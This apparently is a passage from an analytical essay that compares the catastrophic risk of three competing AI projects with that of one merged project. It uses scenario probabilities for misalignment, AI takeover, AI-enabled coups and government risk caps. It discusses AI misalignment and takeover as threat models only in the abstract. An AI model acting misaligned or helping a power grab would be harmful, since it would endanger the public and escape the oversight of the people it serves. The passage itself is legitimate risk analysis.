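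| AI Futures Project, 2026, as Gan uses it | Catastrophic failure or loss of control while three companies develop at full speed for 18 months | 75% |
| AI Futures Project, 2026, as Gan uses it | The same companies, if outside assessors estimate each one's risk and the government caps it | About 40% |
| Gan, November 2026, lower case | The same two situations, without and with the cap | 25% and 10% |

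The last three rows are scenario inputs, which Gan says are not estimates of catastrophe risk. Published figures may also be lower than people's private estimates. A commenter on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* complained that the effective altruism movement, where much of this debate takes place, had a record of understating AI risk in public.

Hadshar and Davidson's figure is much lower than the inputs imply for three projects. If any one failure is enough, which is the condition least favorable to three projects, an 8 percent chance of misalignment in each gives a combined risk of 22 percent. Each project's chance would have to be about 3.5 percent to bring this down to 10 percent. The total risk would then be 20 percent for three projects and 19 percent for the merged project. Three projects would be safer if merging raised the chance of a catastrophic war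 by just 1.4 percentage points.

The power-grab inputs are closer to what Davidson has said. If each of three projects has a 4 percent chance of a power grab, the chance of at least one is 11.5 percent, close to his 10 percent for the United States. The merged project's 15 percent is higher than his guess, but he wasn't assuming a merger. Coups are so rare in mature democracies that any figure this high comes mostly from the risk AI adds, as Davidson's does.

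In the merged project's inputs, a coup is three times as likely as misalignment. Davidson told AXRP that coups are probably the second most important AI risk, behind AI takeover, but that doesn't necessarily contradict the inputs, because importance also depends on how bad the outcome is. Swapping the two numbers wouldn't change the merged project's total. The comparison depends on how much each risk changes when one project becomes three.

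### Which disagreements lead to which answer

A pessimist about alignment might double the misalignment inputs, to 10 percent for one project and 16 percent for each of three, and cut all the power-grab inputs to a third. The merged project's risk is then 14.5 percent. Three projects have a risk of 43 percent if any failure is enough, 20 if a small lead is decisive, and 7 if defense holds. The pessimist therefore has a much stronger reason to merge, but only if they think aligned systems couldn't contain a misaligned one.

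Optimism about alignment is not always enough to favor three projects. Suppose racing still makes misalignment 1.6 times as likely in each of three projects as in a merged one, and the power-grab inputs return to their original values. If a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, three projects are safer only when the merged project's chance of misalignment is below about 1 percent. Hadshar and Davidson's preference for several projects is easier to defend if we also accept their claims that merging would do little for alignment and that good projects can help the rest.

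People also disagree about how much a merger would add to the risk of a coup. Hadshar and Davidson give two reasons the difference could be smaller than it looks. Chief executives in a fierce race might find it easier to justify skipping internal checks, which would raise the 4 percent figure. A merger could also slow the United States so much that China kept up, and global power would then be less concentrated than if American companies had won easily. They give the second possibility little weight because it depends on several uncertain conditions. Neither point would matter much if any single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, because misalignment alone makes three projects worse in that case.

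A common rule that caps each company's risk could matter as much as the number of projects. Suppose we keep the original chances of a power grab but replace the misalignment inputs with Gan's lower case, in which three unregulated companies have a 25 percent risk of catastrophe. If a power grab by any one company is enough for catastrophe, the total risk is 34 percent. The cap lowers it to 20 percent. A complete merger, which in Gan's model is as safe as a perfect common rule, lowers it to 18 percent. The cap provides most of the benefit of merging without creating a single project, which would make a coup easier. With Gan's higher figures, the total falls from 78 percent to 47 percent under the cap and 20 percent under a merger. Someone who accepts those figures would still have a strong reason to favor a merger or a much stricter rule.

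### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation treats every outcome without a catastrophe as equally good. Hadshar and Davidson think a world with several projects is more likely to be pluralist. When any failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, the two arrangements would be equally valuable if a good future after a merger were worth 15 percent less than one with three projects. When a small lead is decisive, a difference of 3 percent would make them equal. But a merged project might also avoid wasteful competition and share its benefits more fairly, so a good future after a merger could instead be worth more.

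The comparison also treats the three projects as identical. An average misalignment risk of 8 percent could mean one careful project at 2 percent and two careless ones at 11. When attack beats defense, so that any one project's failure is enough for a catastrophe, this uneven split barely changes the total risk. But when a small lead is decisive, the total is 17 percent if the careful project is certain to win and 24 percent if one of the others is. A founder who wants to add a careful project should therefore care more about its chance of winning in the second case than in the first.

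Finally, the inputs leave out timing. Gan's full-speed figures cover 18 months, while Davidson's estimate covers 30 years. Davidson expects the danger of AI-enabled coups to appear and be settled within about four years, perhaps without an election in that time, so spreading his 10 percent evenly, at about a third of a percent a year, would understate the risk in those years. He thinks AI systems throughout the government and the army could then make coups almost impossible if their developers had built them to preserve the balance of power. A merger that took two years to complete might miss half of the dangerous period, and the merged project would still exist after the reason for creating it no longer applied.
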